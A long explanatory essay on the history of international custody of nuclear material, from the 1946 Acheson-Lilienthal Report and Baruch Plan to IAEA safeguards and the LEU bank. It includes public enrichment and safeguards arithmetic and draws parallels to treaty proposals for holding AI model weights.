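# International custody of nuclear materials, from the Baruch Plan to the IAEA fuel bank, and what it implies for AI weights

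## What is fissile material, and what can it mean to hold it internationally?

International custody of nuclear material means that an international body, rather than the government that made or bought the material, physically holds it and controls who may take it out. Governments have proposed this repeatedly since 1946, when the United States offered to place dangerous nuclear work everywhere under an international Atomic Development Authority, but they have seldom done it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, mostly inspects material that stays under national control, though it owns a reserve of uranium in Kazakhstan. When have states let an international body hold the material that makes a technology dangerous, and why have they usually refused?

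Writers on AI policy have begun to ask this about model weights, the numbers that training produces and that, with the code to run them, make up an AI model. Several of them want governments to limit the most powerful models by treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a version of such a treaty in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares sharing a jointly trained model to the "nuclear bank" that President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers quarantining weights in the data centre where they were trained, and estimates that this is one to five years away.

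Others doubt that weights suit this treatment. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likens openly released weights to encryption rather than to centrifuges, because anyone can copy and send them instantly. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It borrows from the IAEA's Statute but controls chips because, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), software is "considerably harder to monitor and regulate than nukes". Returning what is held is also a problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses the United States placing resources in escrow to show restraint in AI, and finds it unclear when the country should get them back, a difficulty nuclear negotiators had met long before.

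### Two routes to a bomb

Fissile material is material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction and so fuel a weapon. The main kinds are plutonium and uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. Neither can be mined directly, because natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and only 0.7% uranium-235, and plutonium occurs in nature only in traces.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by the small difference in their mass, today usually by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges. The IAEA classifies uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 as low-enriched (LEU) and uranium with 20% or more as highly enriched (HEU). Ordinary power reactors use uranium enriched to at most about 5%, while weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%.

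Plutonium is made in a reactor, where uranium-238 in the fuel captures neutrons and decays into plutonium-239. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, a chemical plant can dissolve the spent fuel and extract the plutonium, a step called reprocessing. The spent fuel's intense radioactivity makes this work hard, but it also protects the plutonium from theft until reprocessing separates it.

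To plan inspections, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) puts it at 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in HEU, or 75 kg of uranium-235 contained in LEU. These figures allow for losses in manufacture.

The IAEA's significant quantities are not the minimum amounts needed for a weapon, though people often quote them that way. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019), a textbook from Brookhaven National Laboratory, explains that only the nuclear-weapon states knew the real amounts from experience, so the Agency relied on a 1967 United Nations report and chose, as a matter of policy, the quantity for a state's first weapon. Two critics cited in the textbook put the plutonium figure as low as 1 to 3 kg for a technically advanced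 state. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) reports that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg, and that if the IAEA did the same, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often. The Agency is short of money, so the choice of number is political as well as technical.

### How much of the work is already in the stock

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in kilograms of separative work, also called separative work units. The idea goes back to the physicist Paul Dirac, who in 1941, as FAS's *Separation Theory* recounts, gave each quantity of gas a "value" equal to its mass times a function of its composition:

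V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Here x is the fraction of uranium-235. Separative work is the value that comes out of the plant minus the value that went in. Call the masses of feed, product and waste F, P and W, and their uranium-235 fractions f, p and w. The waste stream goes by the name of "tails". Uranium and uranium-235 must both balance, so F = P + W and Ff = Pp + Ww, which gives:

F = P (p − w) / (f − w)

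S = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

For an ideal plant, S is proportional to the total flow of material through the machines, and therefore to the energy and capital that enrichment requires (MIT, *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work*, 2001).

Making 1 kg of 90% uranium from natural uranium (0.711%), with tails of 0.25%, takes 0.8975 / 0.00461 = 194.7 kg of feed, of which 193.7 kg ends up as tails. The values per kilogram are 1.758 for the product, 5.959 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. This gives S = 1.76 + 1,154.17 − 947.90, or about 208 units.

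A significant quantity of HEU is 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount contained in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. The same formula shows how close each kind of stock already is to yielding that amount.

| Starting material | Uranium needed for one significant quantity | Share of the work already done | Work remaining (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711% | 5,400 kg | 0% | 5,780 |
| 4.95% | 530 kg | 72% | 1,630 |
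| 20% | 126 kg | 91% | 530 |
| 60% | 42 kg | 98% | 130 |
| 90% | 28 kg | 100% | 0 |

The early steps take so much work because nearly all the material in them is uranium-238 that the plant has to remove. By the time enrichment reaches 4.95%, the plant has removed nine-tenths of the mass. The table assumes tails of 0.25% throughout, but a government in a hurry, with plenty of feed, could do even less work by discarding richer tails.

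A small plant with a capacity of 5,000 separative work units a year would need about fourteen months to produce a significant quantity from natural uranium, four months from uranium enriched to 4.95%, and less than ten days from uranium enriched to 60%. These figures exclude the time needed to rearrange its centrifuges.

Power-reactor uranium is of little use for weapons to a host country or a thief without an enrichment plant, but of considerable use to a country that has one, so the custodian's main worry is who receives it. For HEU, and for separated plutonium, which needs no enrichment, the vault is nearly the last barrier. The IAEA estimates that a prepared state could turn plutonium or HEU metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days, their pure compounds in one to three weeks, and LEU in three to twelve months. Its inspectors therefore aim to detect a diversion of LEU within a year,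 but Rosenthal and colleagues note that this goal dates from the era of huge, slow gaseous-diffusion plants and would be much shorter if it were set now with centrifuges in mind.

### Counting it

Safeguards are the accounting and inspection by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The state keeps the material. The bookkeeping resembles a bank statement, with one awkward extra term:

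opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 50 kg of separated plutonium, receives 800 kg in spent fuel, ships 790 kg and measures 57 kg at the end. That leaves 3 kg unaccounted for (50 + 800 − 790 − 57). The gap need not mean theft, because plutonium sticks in pipes and every measurement carries an error. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1% (one standard deviation) in such a plant's material balance, and 1% of 800 kg is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. At that scale, accounting alone cannot reliably distinguish the theft of a bomb's worth of plutonium from an ordinary year. An operator could also overstate the plutonium in waste, where the expected uncertainty is 25%, and secretly remove the same amount of separated plutonium.

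A vault full of sealed cans is much easier to inspect. The inspector counts items, and the material unaccounted for should be zero. A state could still cheat. Rosenthal and colleagues imagine forty cans of about 2 kg each, four of which the state has emptied. An inspector who examines eighteen cans at random has about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the empty ones. Tipping the can would expose it, unless the state has put in something of the right weight, which a portable neutron detector would reveal. If the state has instead skimmed 0.1 kg from each can, the inspector needs precise measurements or a laboratory sample. These problems are manageable, which is one reason proposals for international storage have looked more practical than proposals to police every working plant.

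Safeguards cannot physically stop a state from taking material. They deter by the risk of discovery, and for unirradiated plutonium and HEU the IAEA's goal is to discover a diversion within a month. That is longer than the one to three weeks given above for making weapon components, so a well-prepared state might finish them before the inspectors' next visit.

### Four ways to hold a stockpile

A hypothetical country, Arden, has 400 sealed cans, each holding 2 kg of plutonium (800 kg in total, or 100 significant quantities), and a reprocessing plant that fills more cans every year. An international agency could have any of four relationships to the plutonium and the plant, from weakest to strongest.

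| Arrangement | Who owns the cans, and who holds the keys? | Arden wants 100 kg for a reactor | Arden wants 8 kg for a bomb | Arden wants to separate more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of national stocks | Arden; Arden | Takes it and reports the move | Takes it; inspectors can only raise the alarm | Goes ahead |
| Custody with national title | Arden; the agency | Applies to the agency for its own property | Must deceive the agency or break in | Goes ahead, and may have to deposit the surplus |
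| International ownership | The agency; the agency or its contractor | Applies as a customer | Must deceive the agency or seize property that is not Arden's | Goes ahead, unless the agency also owns all new plutonium |
| International operation of plants | The agency; the agency | Applies as a customer | Must seize the vault or the plant, or build a secret plant | Needs the agency to agree |

Iran shows the limits of inspecting national stocks, because inspectors could count its uranium but had no power to keep it anywhere. Before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that the country had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten significant quantities by the arithmetic above. Inspectors have not been able to verify how much survived or where it is. In September 2026 the Agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its Board that it had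 been unable to verify the Iranian programme for over a year, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *IAEA's Grossi*. In November the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council said that the country would not "remove a single atom" of its enriched uranium, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026).

Under custody with national title, how much control a state gives up depends on the release rule, meaning the conditions under which the custodian must, may or must not hand material over. Arden gives up little more than the convenience of storing its plutonium at home if the agency must release it whenever Arden names a civilian reactor, but a good deal of control over its energy policy if the agency may refuse. Arden would then care who votes on releases. Under either rule, once 100 kg has left the vault for the reactor, the agency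 must rely on inspections again.

International ownership gives an agency the right to decide what happens to the material, but not necessarily physical control of it. The IAEA owns the LEU in Kazakhstan, yet the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, which operates the store, has the prime responsibility for its safety and security, according to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*. If an agency owned Arden's cans but left Arden's guards in charge, it would have less physical control than a custodian with its own locks and no title. So the order from weakest to strongest holds only if the agency gets physical possession along with ownership.

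Of these arrangements, only international operation gives the agency direct control over production. It also requires the largest concession from Arden, because foreigners would run part of its industry. The agency would still need inspectors, since Arden might build a second plant in secret. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, whose declared material was under safeguards, had a large secret nuclear weapons programme.

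None of the four gives the agency troops to defend the material. If the vault is on Arden's soil, Arden's soldiers can open it, but the agency's custody means they can't do so secretly. Moving the cans to another country would put them beyond Arden's reach, but Arden would then have to trust the host.

### Dates

- **1946:** The United States proposes an international Atomic Development Authority.
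- **1953:** President Eisenhower proposes an international agency to receive and store fissile material.
- **1957:** The IAEA comes into being.
- **1971:** The IAEA's Board adopts the model agreement for safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- **1982:** Talks on International Plutonium Storage stall.
- **2010:** The IAEA's Board decides to set up the LEU Bank.
- **2019:** The LEU Bank receives its uranium in Kazakhstan.
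- **2025:** MIRI publishes its draft agreement on artificial superintelligence.

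## What did the American plans of 1946 want the world to own?

In 1946 the United States proposed the strongest of these arrangements, an international agency that would own the dangerous material and run the plants that made it. The proposal came in two versions, three months apart. In January a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, recruited five consultants to work out a plan, chaired by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity. The only physicist among them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The consultants worked nearly full time for seven weeks on *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United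 Nations.

The second version came from Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to represent the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. His speech to the Commission on 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), kept most of the consultants' scheme and added penalties.

The consultants' Authority would have owned, or controlled by lease, every useful deposit of uranium or thorium, and it would have done all the mining. It would also have owned the refineries, the stocks of ore and metal, the enrichment plants, the reactors that make plutonium, and all the fissile material the plants and reactors produced. Governments could use some of that material, but only on lease. The Authority would also have sold the by-products of its mines, such as radium and vanadium.

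### Why the consultants gave up on inspection

The consultants first tried to make inspection work. A treaty would ban bombs, governments would run their own mines, reactors and enrichment plants, and inspectors would check that nobody diverted nuclear material to weapons. They concluded unanimously that this could not provide security, for reasons that were only partly technical.

Peaceful and military nuclear work share most of their steps. Both need uranium and either enrichment or a reactor. A government that has promised not to make bombs can therefore legally do nearly everything needed to make them, so an inspector has to establish what the government intends as well as what it is doing.

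That would take many inspectors. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 for a single gaseous-diffusion plant. The inspectors would have to check people as well as meters and ledgers, question staff of any rank, and track where scientists, and probably students, worked. Barnard and colleagues expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also doubted that capable people would take the job, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

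A police force would also fall behind the technology. Nuclear engineering was changing quickly, and inspectors could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Operators would learn of new methods first, and those who planned to cheat would keep them secret.

The consultants saw national rivalry as the main difficulty. Rich uranium deposits existed in far fewer places than oil, and according to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, competition for the ore might by itself produce "intolerable tensions". Any reactor that a rival built for electricity could also produce plutonium. A government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have good reason to start its own secret programme, and the neighbour, suspecting this, would have the same reason. Inspection leaves that rivalry in place and may make it worse, because each visit is an open sign that the host's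 good faith is in doubt.

The conclusion was too strong. Most countries that have since accepted IAEA inspection have never built a bomb, although many run reactors. But the weaknesses the consultants identified were real, as Iran shows.

### How ownership would expose a cheat

The consultants proposed making the activity itself illegal for governments. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any government mine would be a violation, or "red light" as they called it, and nobody would have to work out why the government had opened the mine.

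Suppose Arden, the hypothetical country with the 400 cans, builds a reactor that makes plutonium. If the law bans only bombs and relies on inspection, the reactor is legal, and inspectors must measure Arden's plutonium year after year to see whether any is missing. Under the Authority's monopoly, Arden breaks the law when it starts building the reactor, well before there is any plutonium to measure.

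Physics and geology made this look practical. Uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, so whoever controlled it would control every later stage of production. Thorium can also yield an explosive, but only with a substantial amount of uranium, and the consultants included it in case some uranium got past the controls. Both elements occur in high concentrations only under special geological conditions, which limited the area the Authority would have to survey. Neither had much commercial use yet, so few owners would lose by the change.

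A warning sign is useful only if someone sees it, so the Authority would still have had to search for secret mines, and its geologists would have needed a standing right to re-survey any region. For other suspicious sites, the consultants suggested that the Authority take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to let the inspectors in. They did not say what should happen if the government refused. They relied mostly on their belief that a programme running all the way from mine to bomb would be too big to hide.

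That was reasonable in 1946, when enriching uranium took a huge plant that consumed enormous amounts of power, like the one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The consultants rightly cautioned that this was "not a law of nature". A centrifuge plant big enough to supply a small weapons programme fits inside an ordinary industrial building and draws little power.

A plant's accounts would still have contained measurement error if the Authority had owned the plant, and a disloyal employee could have exploited it. But an owner can make the accounting easier, while an outside inspector has to take the plant as it is. The Authority could have refused to mine a deposit that was hard to audit, or chosen one method of separating isotopes over another because it was easier to monitor.

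The consultants also wanted the same people to do development and inspection. Engineers from the Authority would visit a licensed reactor to give technical advice, and would notice anything odd. Barnard and colleagues expected this to work far better than direct inspection, and hoped that the Authority would need large-scale inspection only for raw materials.

### Dividing safe work from dangerous work

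The consultants did not want the Authority to own everything, because they thought a total monopoly would be hard to live under and would bring back much of the suspicion they had found in inspection. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, an activity is dangerous if it solves, or could with subtle alterations solve, any one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing fissile material of suitable quality and quantity, and turning that material into weapons. A mine is dangerous by this test even though it cannot produce a bomb alone.

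The Authority alone would carry out:

- prospecting, mining and refining of uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium
- enrichment of uranium
- operation of reactors that make plutonium, and of the plants that extract it
- research on atomic explosives

Governments and companies could carry out, mostly under licence:

- work with radioactive tracers in medicine, science and industry
- operation of small research reactors using "denatured" fuel, which a bomb-maker could not readily use
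- operation of large power reactors using denatured fuel, with some supervision

The consultants called the power reactors "more marginal" for safety, but without them private industry would have had little to do. Even so, for every kilowatt these reactors generated, the Authority would have had to generate about one more in the dangerous reactors that made their fuel, so an international monopoly would have produced about half of the world's atomic power.

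The plan to abolish atomic weapons included an international laboratory for studying them. The consultants reasoned that an agency could not tell which activities had become dangerous unless it understood how bombs might improve.

The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives the Authority the job of continually re-examining it. The charter would have to settle who could move the line. Some changes might need the approval of individual governments, some only that of a UN organ such as the Security Council, and some only a decision by the Authority. If a change needed the Council's approval, any of the five countries with a veto could have blocked it to keep its own plants classed as safe. It would have been even harder to take an activity back from countries that had already built an industry on it, a problem the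 consultants raised but did not solve.

### Denaturing

Denaturing means mixing fissile material with another isotope of the same element that makes it unsuitable for bombs but leaves it usable in reactors. An ordinary chemical plant cannot separate the isotopes because they are chemically alike.

Both kinds of licensed reactor depended on denaturing. The Authority would lease out only denatured plutonium or uranium-235. The consultants estimated that a state diverting the fuel of one power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons from it.

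Doubts about denaturing surfaced within weeks. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, convened a group of its scientists, and on 9 April 1946 the Department of State released a statement by twelve of them, including Oppenheimer. They wrote that no system of control could rest on denaturing alone. Undoing it would take a state one to three years if it first had to build a separation plant, but only some months if it already had one. In some cases denatured material would still make a weapon, though a much less effective one. *Minutes of Meeting of Prime Ministers* records a speaker saying that same year that the success of the American scheme seemed to depend on denaturing, and that scientists appeared sceptical of it. Baruch said in his speech that the public had overestimated it.

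For uranium, denaturing partly works. The obvious isotope to add to uranium-235 is uranium-238, and adding enough produces what the IAEA now calls LEU, which nobody can make directly into a practical bomb. But uranium at 20% has already had most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, and even a small plant could turn it into a bomb's worth of HEU in under six weeks. Uranium-238 also turns into plutonium inside a reactor. The consultants wanted licensed power reactors designed so that nobody could insert extra uranium, but fuel denatured with uranium-238 already contains it.

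Denaturing does not work for plutonium. The natural candidate for a denaturant is plutonium-240, which emits stray neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion, but weapon designers can work around this. According to the US Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997), designers can make a nuclear weapon from virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes, although some are less convenient than others.

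This undermines the consultants' compromise between monopoly and freedom. If the Authority also kept the power reactors, it would come close to the total monopoly that the consultants thought the world would find hard to accept. If governments ran them, some would hold fuel that they could turn into bombs within months, and security would again depend heavily on inspectors.

### A balance of plants

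The Authority's plants had to be on some country's territory, and that country could seize them. The consultants did not think the Authority could defend them by force. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said a United Nations guard would be "little more than a token". It proposed instead that the charter spread plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a "strategic balance". If one country seized the plants on its territory, others could take over the plants on theirs.

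The first country to seize a plant would gain a working facility and any fissile material stored there. To limit this, the Authority would keep its stocks as low as sensible engineering allowed and, where practical, denatured or in low concentrations. The consultants claimed that, under those conditions, a country would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect a war significantly. Baruch was less optimistic and thought a country might produce a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret, whereas one starting from nothing might need several years.

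The consultants' estimate of one year is for building an arsenal large enough to affect a war, so a first bomb could come sooner. The estimate also assumes that the store contains little plutonium or HEU metal, which a prepared state could make into weapon components within days. Because the other countries would start from similar plants, the country that struck first would lead by however much it had prepared beforehand.

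Such a balance protects only countries that have a plant, or an ally with one. The consultants promised security to "the major powers", which left smaller countries to depend on those powers. The balance also meant building plants in countries that had none, which by Baruch's figures would cut the time they needed to make a bomb from several years to one at most. The consultants accepted that some time would be lost because they did not believe the American monopoly could last. In 1946 all the large plants were in the United States, and other countries had no protection except American goodwill or a secret programme of their own.

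### What Baruch changed

The consultants' plan assumed that a clear warning would lead to action. Oppenheimer told Baruch's team in April that the American people would act quickly if another country broke the agreement. John Hancock, a member of the team, was unconvinced. He wrote in *Memorandum of Conversation* that everyone had known Germany and Japan were rearming before the war, but the other countries had not prepared. He doubted that Americans would respond to a foreign government's violation by attacking with atomic bombs, and he called this "the crux of the issue".

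The consultants had said nothing about penalties. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, they left penalties out because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. OSTI calls adding enforcement Baruch's one major change, but he also altered the clause on mines.

The consultants wanted the Authority to own or lease every useful deposit and to dig the ore itself. Baruch asked for "dominion" over uranium and thorium, but the form of control would vary with the geology and economics of each deposit. He also wanted to interfere as little as possible with existing private, corporate and state arrangements. A mining company could presumably have gone on working under the Authority's supervision. That would have made violations harder to spot, because a private mine might be lawful and an inspector would have to ask where its ore was going. Baruch was stricter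 about plants that made dangerous quantities of fissile material. The Authority would have complete managerial control of them and would own what they produced.

On punishment, Baruch named five offences:

1. possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
2. possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb illegally
3. seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed
4. wilfully interfering with the Authority's work
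5. creating or running a dangerous project without a licence, or in breach of one

Baruch wanted penalties to be as immediate and certain as possible but left their severity to the negotiating governments. He also pointed to the Nuremberg trials, then in progress, as a precedent for punishing individuals.

Baruch wanted penalties for violators, but the veto stood in the way. The UN Charter let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China each veto a Security Council decision to punish a country, so any of the five could break the treaty and then block its own punishment. Baruch proposed removing this veto, but only for atomic energy. The Council could then have voted to punish a great power, but it would still have needed an army to enforce the decision. Forcing the Soviet Union or the United States to hand back a plant would probably have meant war, with or without the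 veto.

The order of stages changed less. The consultants insisted only that the Authority gain control of raw materials first. They left the order of the other steps to negotiation, since it could vary without harming the plan. In its covering letter, Acheson's committee sketched a sequence from raw materials to production plants to explosives, with secrets released at a matching pace. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, attributes the insistence on a step-by-step transition to that committee. Baruch wanted the charter to fix the stages, or at least the means of passing from one to the next. He also added a condition to the last stage, that penalties be in place before the United States gave up its bombs.

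| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium and thorium deposits | Authority owns or leases them, and does the mining | Authority has "dominion"; form of control varies |
| Plants making fissile material | Authority owns and runs them | Authority manages them and owns the product |
| Licensed reactors | National or private, with leased denatured fuel | Much the same, with a warning about denaturing |
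| Violations | A danger signal; other countries decide what to do | Named international crimes with set penalties |
| Veto in the Security Council | No change proposed | No protection for violators |
| Stages | Raw materials first; the rest negotiable | Charter fixes the stages or how to move between them |
| American bombs | Production ends at an unspecified stage | Production ends once control and penalties are working |

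Reporters asked Truman whether he had directed Baruch to use the Acheson report. According to the American Presidency Project's transcript, he answered that Baruch had stated American policy at the President's direction.

### When the United States would have given up its bombs

Neither plan set a date for the United States to stop making bombs. Acheson's committee wrote that the country need not stop when it proposed the plan, or when the Authority opened. It would have to stop at some stage, and the American government would decide when, "in the light of all the facts of the world situation". Nations would lose the legal right to own atomic weapons only once the plan was in full operation, which would take years.

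Baruch set more definite conditions. Governments first had to agree on an adequate system of control, including a renunciation of the bomb, then put it into effective operation and set punishments for violations. The United States would then stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones as the treaty required, and give the Authority full information on producing atomic energy. Baruch did not say who would judge whether the control was adequate or effective. He also made the offer subject to American constitutional processes, so the United States would keep its bombs if the Senate or the President found the system inadequate.

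Until then the United States would keep its advantage. One of the consultants' tests for any plan was whether a country such as the United States would still be relatively secure if the plan failed. Theirs passed easily because, according to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, plants for making fissile material would remain on American soil throughout the transition. Early on, the United States would mainly give up information. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed for the negotiations might save a well-equipped country as much as a year of the five it would otherwise need to build a bomb.

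The American plans required other governments to accept inspectors, surveys and the loss of their uranium before the United States gave up any weapons. The same speaker who told the prime ministers about denaturing also objected that the United States seemed to be offering no military secrets until other countries could have discovered them on their own. Wu records that in 1945 the science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant estimated that the Soviet Union would need three to four years to build a bomb, while Groves thought twenty more likely. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, so a slow transition might have outlasted the monopoly that the United States was offering to give up. On 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegation proposed the opposite order, with a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of existing bombs before any system of control.

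## Why was the Baruch Plan rejected, and could it have succeeded?

The American plan needed the agreement of the Soviet Union, the country most likely to build the next bomb, and never got it. On 19 June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered with a treaty that would ban the production, storage and use of atomic weapons, which only the United States then had. Governments would have three months from the treaty's entry into force to destroy their bombs, finished or unfinished, and six months to pass laws punishing violators, according to the text he quoted two years later at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948).

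Gromyko also proposed two committees, one to organise the exchange of scientific information and the other to work out how to check compliance. He said little about what inspectors would do, and he insisted on keeping the veto.

### Three years of deadlock

Most of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission sided with the United States. In July Gromyko told them that the Soviet government could not accept the American proposals, either as a whole or in part. The delegates then asked a committee of scientists whether control was technically possible, and the scientists answered that they knew of no reason why it should not be. A Soviet scientist signed their report, which The Spectator (1946) took as the first sign that the Soviet position might be changing. But the Soviet member also called the findings "hypothetical and conditional", because most of the facts behind them came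 from the United States.

On 30 December 1946 the Commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals. The vote was ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a US government chronology in the online archive of ICAAD, a human-rights group. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* dates the vote to 31 December, the day the report went to the Security Council. The Soviet Union did not need to vote against the report, because any action on it required the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviets had a veto.

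Baruch resigned soon afterwards, but the talks continued. On 11 June 1947 the Soviet Union finally described the inspections it would accept. In September the Commission's majority set out its own plan in more detail, and this time the Soviet Union voted against it.

| | Majority plan, 1947 | Soviet position, 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants making fissile material | The agency owns and runs them | Governments keep them |
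| Building new nuclear plants | Needs the agency's licence | Each government decides |
| Declared sites | Agency staff work there and inspect | Inspectors visit periodically |
| Suspected secret sites | Wide rights of search, some requiring a warrant | Special investigations when there are grounds for suspicion |
| Existing bombs | Go once safeguards protect every country | Go first, under a separate ban |

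The majority also tried to reassure governments that feared the agency would favour friendly countries. The treaty itself would set how plants and stockpiles were distributed, so that no country gained a military advantage. The agency would hold its property in trust for all the signatories. By late 1948 there was also a proposal for quotas on how much each country could mine and produce.

None of this broke the deadlock, as the Commission admitted in May 1948. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the Commission's reports. In November the General Assembly endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, according to the chronology in ICAAD's archive, but the endorsement was not binding. In September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, and in November the Assembly suspended the talks.

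### The veto

Baruch made the veto central to his case, but Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, argued that the success of such a treaty did not depend on it. They reasoned that war was the only real punishment for a great power, and that the other signatories could go to war without the Security Council's approval. In Wallace's words, the remaining signatories "are free to take what action they feel is necessary".

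The American delegation had found a legal way round the veto. Article 51 of the UN Charter lets countries defend themselves against an armed attack without waiting for the Council. According to Wu's study of the Baruch Plan, an American memorandum suggested that the atomic treaty could define "armed attack" to include some steps leading up to one. Building a secret bomb plant might then have justified a response under Article 51, whatever the Council decided.

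Baruch's demand also reversed American policy. When governments drafted the Charter in 1945, the United States had wanted the veto for itself, because it would not let other countries order American forces into action. Soviet diplomats could reasonably see the change as an attack on the terms they had agreed a year earlier. Baruch then left himself little room to compromise by repeatedly telling the American public that the veto had to go.

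The dispute over the veto probably did not decide the outcome. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that the control agency should decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". No American negotiator tried to find out which cases. Wu blames Baruch, but by her own chronology he had already resigned, so the fault lay with his successors. In June 1948 Gromyko told the Security Council that neither the Council nor the Commission had ever discussed the veto in detail. He listed the veto as a further objection, after a long attack on the agency's ownership of industry and on the order in which each side would make its concessions.

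### Who goes first

The American plan began with a survey of the world's uranium and ended with the disposal of American bombs. Wallace explained to Truman in July 1946 why Moscow would dislike this order. The Soviet Union had only two cards to play, he wrote: the Americans did not know how far its scientists had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States had a stockpile of bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Yet "we are in effect asking her to reveal her only two cards immediately", after which the Americans would decide whether to keep playing.

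This was worse because the Soviet Union could not take back its concession. Once foreign geologists had mapped a uranium deposit, they would always know where it was. If the United States promised to dismantle a bomb in the fifth year, it would still have that bomb in the fourth. It could therefore have abandoned the plan halfway through with its weapons intact and a map of Soviet mines. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call this a "hidden U.S. veto" in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the episode for people who work on governing AI and other new technologies.

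Gromyko's sequence had the same fault in reverse. The United States would have destroyed its bombs within three months, before anyone had agreed how to look for Soviet ones. It had already sent most of its soldiers home after the war, while the Soviet Union had kept a large army. Vannevar Bush, a member of Acheson's committee, warned that giving up the atomic monopoly in a single step would leave the Soviet Union the stronger military power. Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm.

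In 1947 the Soviet delegates came closer to a compromise. They proposed that inspectors enter every existing nuclear fuel plant as soon as the treaty took effect. They then accepted two amendments, one to set up the control agency first and the other to start inspecting mines at the same time as plants. Both sides would have had to open some sites to inspection early. According to Gromyko, the Americans replied that the stages were a separate question to settle later. He was not a neutral witness, but Wu records that the Commission's final report also put off the details of the stages until governments agreed on the basic principles.

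The delegates could not agree on what it meant to destroy a bomb. Dismantling one leaves its plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is the hard part to make and could be used in a new bomb. The Americans therefore wanted to discuss who would control that material. The Soviet delegates agreed that it should go to peaceful uses, but they would not discuss its control separately from the destruction of the weapons.

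### Inspectors and bombers

Even if the steps had been ordered fairly, each side would have had to let the other inspect it. In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offered a general explanation of why this is difficult, which Zaidi and Dafoe apply to 1946. Arms control needs enough inspection to reassure each side that the other is not cheating. But the more inspectors see, the more they learn that would help their own government in a war. A deal is possible only if each side can safely allow as much inspection as the other needs.

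In 1946 there may have been no such overlap. To be confident that the Soviet Union had no secret bomb plant, the Americans would have needed to search widely in a country almost closed to foreigners, and the same search would have revealed targets for American bombers. Soviet leaders had reason to worry about this. While the United States had the only bombs, several of its air force generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting one. Even Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten war.

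Soviet secrecy also hid how much damage the war had done. If the West had known, it might have pressed harder. The United States had a weakness to hide too, because it owned fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, and an inspector would have learned how few bombs backed its threats.

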